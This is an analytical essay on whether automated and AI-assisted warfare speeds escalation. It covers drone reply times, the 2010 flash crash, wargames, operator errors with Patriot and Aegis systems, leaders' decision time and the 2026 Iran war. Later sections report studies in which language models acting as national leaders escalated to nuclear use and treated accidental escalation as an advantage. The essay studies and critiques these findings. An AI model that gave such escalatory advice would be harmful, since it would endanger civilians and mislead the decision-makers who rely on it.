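The time between one attack and the next consists mainly of the time a side takes to detect the attack and decide on a reply, plus the time its weapon takes to reach the target. Automation shortens only the decision. If a drone flies at 50 metres a second and the target is 100 metres away, the flight takes 2 seconds. If a person needs a minute to approve each reply, the interval is 62 seconds, so automating the decision makes the exchange about 30 times faster. If the target is 10 kilometres away,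 the flight takes 200 seconds, and automating the decision cuts the interval from 260 seconds to 200.

Suppose a supervisor needs a minute to notice an exchange, understand it and order a stop. Suppose also that the machines decide almost instantly and that r is 1.2. How much the attacks grow before the stop order then depends mostly on the flight time.

| Weapon and distance | Time per reply | Replies within a minute | Size of the latest attack (first attack = 1) |
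|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s, 100 m away | 2 seconds | 30 | 237 |
| Missile at 500 m/s, 10 km away | 20 seconds | 3 | 1.7 |
| Drone at 50 m/s, 3 km away | 60 seconds | 1 | 1.2 |
| Drone at 50 m/s, 10 km away | 200 seconds | 0 | 1 |

The swarms that Altmann and Sauer imagine, which hover close together in a crisis, belong in the top row. At 10 kilometres, the supervisor gives the order to stop while the first drones sent in reply are still in the air. If the radio link works, he may be able to call them back.

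A supervisor's time to intervene depends on the distance between the weapon and its target, not between the two armies' bases. A drone already circling over an enemy battery has almost no distance left to fly, so a government that moves its drones forward during a crisis shortens that time before anyone has fired. A supervisor can also stop only his own machines. If he stops them after 30 replies, the other side's machines will still fire, and he has to accept a very large final strike without answering it. Officers who doubted that the other side would stop too might hesitate, and every two seconds of hesitation would bring another reply.

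### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other's actions comes from finance. American share prices were already weak on 6 May 2010, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 pm a fund manager's program was selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

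For about nine minutes, high-speed trading firms bought the contracts. Over the next three they sold aggressively, which raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. Few others were buying, so for another minute and a half the high-speed firms traded contracts back and forth among themselves. Each program's output triggered action by another, which is the loop that writers on flash war have in mind.

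At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. No person ordered the pause, and it was too short for people to discuss. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) puts the day's lowest price at the exact moment of the halt. The circuit breakers that stop the whole market never operated, because they required a fall of 10 percent and the Dow Jones index had fallen by about 9 percent.

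The fund's program, which nobody had corrected, kept selling into a rising market until 2.51. Jules Hurst, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes the general point that a driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, whereas an algorithm that makes a mistake lacks the context to stop repeating it. In the model's terms, the pause brought r below 1 by giving buyers time to respond, while the program that had done much of the selling kept following its rule.

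The crash is weaker evidence that automated systems can drive one another out of control than its reputation suggests. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause it and that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. The difference that day was that, for a short time, investors wanted to sell far more than other investors wanted to buy. CME Group also defended the high-speed firms, though it earns its money from trading and published its account four days after the crash. On this evidence, the machines amplified a shock that began with a person's decision to sell. This took 13 minutes, long enough for somebody at the fund to have switched the program off, so lack of time was not the only reason that nobody stopped the fall.

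Some individual shares kept falling after the halt, even though the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2.46 p.m., but orders moved to other venues that did not follow the same rule, and less than two minutes later the shares traded at one cent. Another exchange, Nasdaq, announced that it would cancel trades at prices more than 60 percent away from the market.

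Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no common authority over them, which makes a flash war look more dangerous than a crash. Nobody could impose such a halt on two armies or cancel the sinking of a ship. The Accenture case shows how quickly a brake fails when it applies to only one trading venue, and a brake on one army would always leave its enemy free to act. Even the five-second pause might not work every time. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the American regulators warned that important news could keep prices falling when trading resumed.

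The lack of an authority makes an exchange of attacks harder to stop, but no more likely to start. A runaway exchange can start more easily in a market, which connects everybody's programs all day long, so any order may find a taker within a fraction of a second. Armies keep most of their weapons apart from the enemy's and under orders not to fire. An army can also limit its own machines without anyone's agreement, and governments could negotiate shared limits. Suppose a commander limits his machines to five replies and r is 1.2. The exchange then ends with one unanswered attack about six times as large as the first, instead of reaching 237 times that size after a minute. His side has to absorb that last attack, whereas on the futures exchange everyone stopped together, so nobody gave up an advantage by stopping.

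### Wargames and simulations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, reports on a wargame, an exercise in which players act for the governments and commanders in an invented conflict. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. A summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the players' moves.

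China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI system for advising commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

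In the game, China began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The players for the United States said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

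RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but factors other than speed explain the published moves at least as well. The Americans were baffled by a blockade that a machine had recommended, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed vessels carried little risk. The decision to sink the manned submarine came only after the United States and Japan had judged China's behaviour unacceptable. The summary describes no exchange of fire lasting a few seconds. The automatic missile defences, which came closest to the conditions for a flash war, did not provoke a response.

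Players in RAND's wargame changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve, which suggests that commanders in a crisis may have a reason to remove human control besides the fear of falling behind. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It judged escalation less likely where people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. In the game, though, the more cautious American and Japanese approach left China to decide when to escalate, so an army that keeps people in charge may lose control over when a conflict escalates.

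RAND calls the work exploratory, and the Sasakawa summary notes that a wargame's outcome depends on its participants. In early 2023 researchers ran a different kind of game, a randomised trial of crisis simulations that varied the AI capabilities involved and how uncertain the players were about a rival's. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The trial tested how people plan for fast machines, but not what the machines would do to each other.

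Computer simulations of opposing swarms come closer to that. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a group of attackers against drones defending a valuable target. In one run with 40 attackers and 40 defenders on the same settings, the attackers destroyed all the defenders and then the target. Over many runs, the attackers almost always won when there were few defenders, but their chance of winning fell to zero once the number of defenders passed a critical point. Such a sudden switch limits how far an exchange can grow, because a destroyed swarm cannot reply. It might also tempt a commander to launch everything at once for fear of being just below the critical number. The simulation includes no third party, so it cannot show whether such a fight would spread.

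Other recent studies put large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues told five models, including GPT-4, to act as military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models.

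Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in simulated nuclear crises (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), none of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions in 21 games, and when one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

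GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. On the scale in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, it typically peaked at 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude peaked at around 850 in both. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, each time because a rule simulating accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

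League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*. Their AI players had nuclear weapons and a border dispute, and in two versions of the game they found a way out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which the researchers gave one side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that a game's rules may cause escalation more than the models do, but they ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne offered a menu, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

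These games provide little evidence about whether a supervisor could keep up, because the models took turns and did not need to act faster than anyone. A government choosing its policy is also very different from a drone with a rule for returning fire. The games are more relevant to the claim that machines can make each other escalate. A program that aims to win and has no use for concessions may keep its r above 1 through many rounds, even when it has all the time it needs.

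### What supervisors do with the time they have

An officer may let a machine make a mistake even when there is enough time to stop it. In 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three airmen who died.

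Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements during that phase of the war were successful attacks on real ballistic missiles, so a crew member who had followed the results would have had good reason to trust the system. But the general then in charge of air defence artillery was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. An introduction to a study by the army psychologist John Hawley, published by CNAS, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures for the other two engagements.

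Even a very accurate system can give mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery, and the software mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It will raise about 10 false alarms along with the 10 real ones. A crew that fires at every alarm will be wrong about half the time, even though the software classifies 99.9 percent of the aircraft correctly. In a crisis that never turns into a war, there are no enemy missiles and every alarm is false.

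People can also overrule a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, point out that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted a wrong one. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes, so the crew had far more time than they would in a flash war. More suspicion of computers, which might have saved the pilots in 2003, would not have prevented this shootdown.

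Experiments give some idea of how often people make each mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used a few features, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

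After receiving advice, people changed their minds about 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched in about 20 percent of cases, those with moderate knowledge in about 25 percent, and those who knew most in about 16 percent. Moderate knowledge seems to make people most willing to follow a machine. These figures include sensible switches, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

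In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they counted mistakes in easier rounds where participants could check the answer themselves and the AI had contradicted their first choice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9 percent. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets had about an 8 percent chance of being misled and the comparison group about 18 percent.

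The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, was far more common. Cadets made it in 44 percent of the trials and the public in 45 percent, so whatever made the cadets less gullible did not make them better at accepting good advice. The researchers acknowledge that some cadets may have trusted their own eyes. Cadets identifying pictures for a small amount of course credit are also in a very different situation from a crew that thinks it is under attack. And the design could not detect people who fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The results give some hope that training can reduce the Patriot kind of error, but hardly any that it can reduce the Vincennes kind.

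A supervisor's task differs from the cadets' because an officer who hesitates under supervised autonomy allows the shot, whereas hesitation would prevent it if a person had to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer who fears blame may therefore find it easier not to intervene.

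Speed adds to these problems. In the fastest exchange in the model, three replies take less time than the seven seconds spent judging one picture. Staff may also have far more to judge. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used targeting software called Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Each of the 20 is responsible for about a hundred times as much work, which is efficient but leaves less attention for any one mistake.

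### Where the risk is greatest

Given the flight times and the evidence on supervision, the danger is concentrated where weapons hit almost as soon as a program decides to fire. At long range, an officer may well misjudge the situation, but he has time to take part in the decision. The Sasakawa summary sorts autonomous systems by whether they decide too fast for people to take part. Its fast group includes programs that counter cyberattacks and electronic attacks, and vehicle defences that shoot down anti-tank rockets. Its slow group includes loitering weapons and most swarms. Calling swarms slow seems right for one that sets out from a distant base, but much less so for two that are a hundred metres apart.

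Even at short range, ammunition usually runs out. Suppose two swarms of 100 drones each fight the fastest exchange in the model, starting with one shot. The side that received the first shot runs out of drones at its tenth reply, 38 seconds after the fight began, when the two sides have used about 185 drones between them. Limited ammunition keeps the exchange far below 237 times its original size, but the fight still ends 22 seconds before the supervisor arrives. If an army linked its bases so that an attack on one set off the machines at another, the exchange would have more ammunition.

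In electronic warfare, replies take a fraction of a second, but an exchange soon reaches its limit because a jammer cannot transmit at more than full power. The effects mostly disappear when the jammer is switched off. However, jamming may also cut the supervisor's link to the machines, so he cannot see what they are doing or tell them to stop. If a drone has a rule to attack when it loses contact, the jamming could then escalate into an exchange of missiles.

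Cyber conflict is just as fast, and distance offers no protection because an attack can cross an ocean in well under a second. An intruder usually has to find a way into a network in advance, and the victim can often close it after the first use, so neither side can keep escalating for long with the access it has prepared.

The more serious possibility is that a fast cyber exchange spreads into the networks that serve nuclear forces. Nuclear retaliation itself gains little from machine speed. If the warheads take 20 minutes to arrive, ordering retaliation after one second achieves hardly more than ordering it after ten minutes, and in ten minutes another sensor can show that the alarm was false. But an automatic attack on a military network could disable part of a missile-warning system, creating the same danger of misunderstanding as if the coastal drone had hit a missile-warning radar.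 The officers responsible would have only minutes to think, and some of the instruments they needed would not be working.

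## Does faster fighting push leaders into escalation?

Officers who had lost part of their missile-warning system would still have to tell a president or prime minister what they thought was happening, and that leader would have even less time than they had. But most fast fighting happens far from nuclear forces. Shooting down a drone in half a second instead of a minute doesn't reduce the time a cabinet has to think.

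The speed of combat is how quickly armed forces find, choose and hit targets. Leaders' decision time runs from when they learn they have a choice to make until the last moment when an order would still have the effect they want. Even when combat is fast, leaders can have a long time to decide. Combat aircraft already flew faster than sound in 1962, yet President Kennedy and his advisers spent nearly two weeks on the Cuban missile crisis.

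### How fast combat can use up leaders' time

Fast fighting gives leaders more events to judge. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war that began in February 2026. A president who gave each target one minute would have needed almost 17 hours, so in practice leaders approve types of target and hear about the exceptions afterwards. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that one strike that day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. When such a mistake happens, leaders on both sides have to respond to an event that none of them chose.

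Leaders may also fear losing before they have decided anything. A government that expects a war to last for months can consult its allies and wait for a second report. But if generals say the air force will be gone by tomorrow night, their government may attack bases in a third country while it still has aircraft to send. This could happen even if the generals are wrong.

The most dangerous connection between faster fighting and escalation is through nuclear forces. Armed forces often use the same radars, satellites and radio networks for conventional and nuclear war, and some of the same aircraft, such as the Russian bombers that Ukraine's drones hit in June 2025. In his *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, counted more than 2,000 strikes on Iranian command and control in 38 days and said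 they caused leadership vacuums, paralysis and confusion. He was describing his own campaign, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. But a similar campaign against a nuclear-armed state would probably cut some of the links its leaders need to order retaliation, tempting them to give the order early, whether or not the attacker wanted that.

Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive an attack may plan to launch on warning, which means they must decide before the enemy's missiles arrive. Leaders can wait longer if they trust their second-strike force, because they could still retaliate after an attack.

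### A time budget for a missile attack

Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Staff take 5 minutes to assess the warning, the leader takes 5 to consult advisers, and orders take 5 to reach the missile crews. If the leader wants to launch before the missile lands, he or she has 10 minutes to decide.

| Case | Minutes to impact when detected | Assessment | Consultation | Sending orders | Left to decide |
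|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Software saves 3 minutes on assessment | 25 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Detection comes 10 minutes late | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Late detection and faster assessment | 15 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Damaged network delays the orders | 25 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

Assessment takes 5 minutes, so even instant software would recover only half the time lost to late detection. Late detection is a realistic danger. Satellites can detect a missile's flame soon after launch, but ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. An attack that blinded the satellites or cut their link to the ground station could therefore take more time from a leader than the best software would save, even if the attacker only meant to stop the satellites from helping in a conventional war.

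The steps can overlap, since a leader may start consulting advisers while staff are still checking the warning. If consultation and assessment ran fully in parallel, the original time budget would leave 15 minutes, but the advisers would spend their 5 minutes discussing an unconfirmed warning.

Published estimates of leaders' decision time vary partly because they cover different periods. The 10 to 30 minutes that Altmann and Sauer give for the Cold War covers everything that had to happen before the warheads landed. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, gives three to seven minutes in *From the Shadows* (1996). Subtracting the 15 minutes of fixed steps from Altmann and Sauer's range leaves between zero and 15 minutes, which includes both memoir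 figures. Nobody has measured these times during a real attack.

Gates's figure comes from a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was told by telephone at three in the morning that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before waking Carter. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that the other warning systems showed nothing. If the assessment had been shorter, he would have woken Carter, who would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond to a false alarm.

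### Petrov's few minutes

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer of 1983, was also part of the assessment step. In the early hours of 26 September, the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were especially bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He dismissed the alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

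Suppose software had replaced Stanislav Petrov in 1983 and passed the alarm straight to the Soviet leaders, saving three minutes. They would have had 13 minutes instead of 10, but would have spent them deciding how to respond to five missiles that did not exist. Extra time helps leaders little if it comes from removing the check that would have caught the mistake. Staff could instead use the three minutes for a second check, leaving the leaders 10 minutes and a better report.

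It is hard to say how close this came to war. If the general staff had waited, it could also have seen that the radars showed nothing, so Petrov's report may not have been the last safeguard. But waiting would have used up much of the time available to decide.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 25 March, CENTCOM commander Cooper announced that American forces had struck over 10,000 targets, an average of nearly 400 a day (Iran International, *US hit over 10,000 targets in Iran, CENTCOM commander says*, 2026). He credited AI tools with reducing work that had taken hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said threat warnings reached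 American cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the campaign slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list had also probably run down, and staff needed time to identify and validate new targets.

The decision to start the war came before the first strike, so a high tempo cannot have caused it. Commentators mostly attribute the decision to how President Trump used advice. Just Security argues that at each major stage intelligence officers raised difficulties and he chose the account with fewer of them. *Missing Intelligence*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds little sign that the intelligence agencies influenced the White House. *How an Iranian ‘kill list’ reshaped Trump’s approach to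 war* (Datoc and Quarshie, 2026) reports allies' claims that a personal grudge influenced his choices.

Leaders' expectation of speed may still have mattered. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. If he is right, fast targeting can push leaders towards escalation by making a war look short and cheap, even when they have plenty of time to think. Feldstein was interpreting events from outside the government, so the explanation is plausible but undocumented.

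Trump's deadlines are a better test of time pressure. On 21 March he gave Iran 48 hours to meet his demands, then set four more deadlines and replaced each in turn (Good Morning America, 2026). On the morning of 7 April, Iranian leaders told Pakistan, the mediator, that they would stop exchanging messages with Washington (The New York Times, *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran*). That evening Trump announced a two-week ceasefire, about 90 minutes before the deadline after which he had threatened to destroy Iran's power plants (PBS, *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation*). Both governments had changed course within a day, during a bombing campaign that had killed Iran's supreme leader at its start.

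These deadlines, unlike the one a missile in flight imposes, could be moved by the person who set them. The speed of the strikes may have made the threat more frightening, because an air force that had hit 1,000 targets in a day could plausibly have destroyed the power plants in a night. Iran's leaders would then have had almost no time to change their minds after refusing, though they had known about the threat for weeks.

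The clearest sign that tempo affected a decision comes from July. A ceasefire agreed in June had broken down, and American forces had spent two weeks bombing targets around the Strait of Hormuz. *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets* (Güngör, 2026) reports, based on anonymous sources quoted by Axios, that Cooper then told the White House his targets were "mostly exhausted" and that more strikes would serve no strategic purpose without a major escalation. Trump suspended the bombing on 24 July.

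A force that strikes quickly finishes its target list sooner, and its leaders then have to choose between stopping and finding bigger targets. With a list of 4,000 targets, a force that strikes 400 a day reaches that choice in 10 days, while one that strikes 50 a day takes 80. In the extra 70 days, negotiators might reach a settlement, or the war might widen for some other reason. In July, the pace of strikes brought the choice forward but did not determine it. On 31 July, CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* reported plans to widen the strikes within days, though officials had not made a final decision.

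Other reasons for the pause were at least as strong. Vice President JD Vance opposed a wider war, and Omani officials had just arrived in Tehran for talks. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that air-defence interceptors were running low (Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets*). American forces had already used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors by April. Heavy fighting had used up interceptors that the United States would have needed to protect its bases in a larger war, which gave leaders a reason for restraint.

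American leaders had days or weeks to make each of these decisions, and Iran could not threaten them with a nuclear attack. The war is therefore weak evidence about how leaders behave when they have only minutes. It was still going on as of late November.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders who are short of time may ask software what to do. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving language models the leader's role in an invented crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worked on two early studies, including one by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. According to Axios, the models in her group's games included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. In another 2024 study, Schneider, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and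 China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. AI companies have since replaced all of these models.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* used a much more elaborate design, in which three models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see the other's move. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons aimed at military targets. The headline of King's College London's announcement applies the same percentage to nuclear signalling, which includes threats that nobody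 carries out.

Twelve games had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. The other nine had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of those wins, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" before choosing a nuclear strike.

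A last turn can make escalation the better choice for a losing player. Suppose the player thinks a nuclear strike has a 30 percent chance of rescuing its position and waiting has a 40 percent chance. If it cares only about winning, it should wait. On the last turn, the chance from waiting drops to zero, so the strike becomes the better choice even though it is no more likely to work than before.

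Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario's story. In one scenario with a deadline, players were told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required nuclear action. In another, they were told to consider all options because defeat meant the end of their nation's independence. The mineral race is a cleaner comparison because nobody faced destruction. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, but the race's rules gave everything to whoever was ahead at the end.

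GPT-5.2 also accounted for almost all of the change. On Payne's scale, its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The deadline limited the number of turns, not how long a model had to think. The closest real-world comparison is a leader who believes this is the last chance to use a weapon before losing it, as in a crisis where each side expects to be attacked.

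Payne also simulated accidents. When a player took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the program might replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. That player learned that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the harsher action. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. At 10 percent per action, 15 nuclear-level actions have about a 79 percent chance of producing at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

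The players could have announced publicly that an escalation was an accident, but in several of the passages Payne quotes, they treat the confusion as an advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Accidents took GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice, once when it had chosen an option one step below that level and once when it had chosen an option three steps below. (Some of the paper's footnotes say it chose all-out war, which contradicts the main text.) Gemini deliberately launched the tournament's only other all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* mocks the press coverage by turning those three events into an equally alarming headline.

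Leaders have sometimes handled such an accident better than the models did. When Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane in October 1962, Moscow had not approved the attack, and American leaders held off retaliating. CNAS (2024) cites this case in arguing that unauthorised wars are rare. However, the American leaders had hours to consider whether Moscow had ordered the attack, and a leader with six minutes would not have that time.

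In a simpler experiment, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes how nine models were asked to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a crisis with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the other country could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality, and it had the same meaning in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

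When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning easily, so that a launch gained almost nothing, those rates fell to 40 percent and zero. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate also fell, from 53 to 13 percent. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

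Touchent then varied the language of the analysis separately from the language of the question. Sonnet received the easy-win situation in English, with an added instruction to write all its analysis in English or in Japanese. It launched in 93 percent of runs with English analysis and 37 percent with Japanese. Without the added instruction, the rate was 40 percent, so a seemingly harmless request to analyse in English affected the advice about as much as the change of language did. The Japanese analyses often weighed the moral cost of a launch, though Touchent could not show that this reasoning caused the restraint.

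### What survives the objections

Payne accepts the most obvious objection, that nobody proposes letting a language model make nuclear decisions. A June commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that fear of this distracts from more realistic threats. Payne's tournament also had too few games to establish most of its patterns with statistical confidence, and the companies have since released newer models.

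Panda and Reddie (2026) go further in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (*War on the Rocks*, 21 April). They think calling such experiments wargames is a category error, because a wargame studies how people judge a situation under pressure. In their view, a game between language models provides data about language models and hardly any about nuclear crises between governments run by people. They praise Payne's design and say he was more careful than the headlines.

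Panda and Reddie also expected the models to escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and they usually keep their doubts private. The public record used to train a model therefore contains much more about escalating than about accepting a defeat or ending a nuclear war. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it, and they admit that it is hard to tell why a model made a particular choice.

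League and Dawson suspect that the game itself also pushes models towards escalation. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and Payne's rules gave victory to whoever took enough territory. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation and proposes concrete ones, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, informed by exercises with human players. But a model given a historical scenario may repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

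Given these objections, the 95 percent figure is not evidence of how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear. But a model can still give opposite advice when somebody changes the deadline, the goal or the language. This finding does not depend on the games being realistic, because a staff officer who asks a model for advice also has to state a goal and choose a language. A model that looked cautious in one kind of test may not be cautious in a crisis. GPT-5.2, for example, would have seemed restrained to anyone who had seen only Payne's open-ended games.

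This matters for machines that advise people as well as for machines in command. Military staffs already use language models close to combat. According to The Washington Institute, Claude was used inside Maven, the American targeting software, in the Iran war. Advising a president on whether to widen a war is a very different task, but if a president did ask a model, the time available would matter a great deal. Given two days, staff could ask the question in several ways, notice that the answers disagreed and ignore the model, but in 10 minutes they might get only one answer. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice, but they were judging aircraft they could see for themselves, and staff could not check advice about widening a war that way.

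League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model to find out whether the escalation comes from the stated goals, the options the model is given or the model itself. They also want wargames to study teams of people and AI. Such a game could give human players a model's advice and a time limit, then remove one or the other, to test directly whether time pressure makes leaders follow advice they would otherwise reject.

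## Do attacks by and on unmanned systems provoke less retaliation?

Most crises involve smaller decisions than whether to use a nuclear weapon. When a rival shoots down one of its aircraft, a government may have hours or days to choose a response. If the aircraft had no crew, the rival has killed or captured nobody, so the government can more easily choose not to retaliate. But leaders who expect this may send machines to places where they would not send people, and their rivals may shoot at those machines more readily.

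### Experiments with lost aircraft

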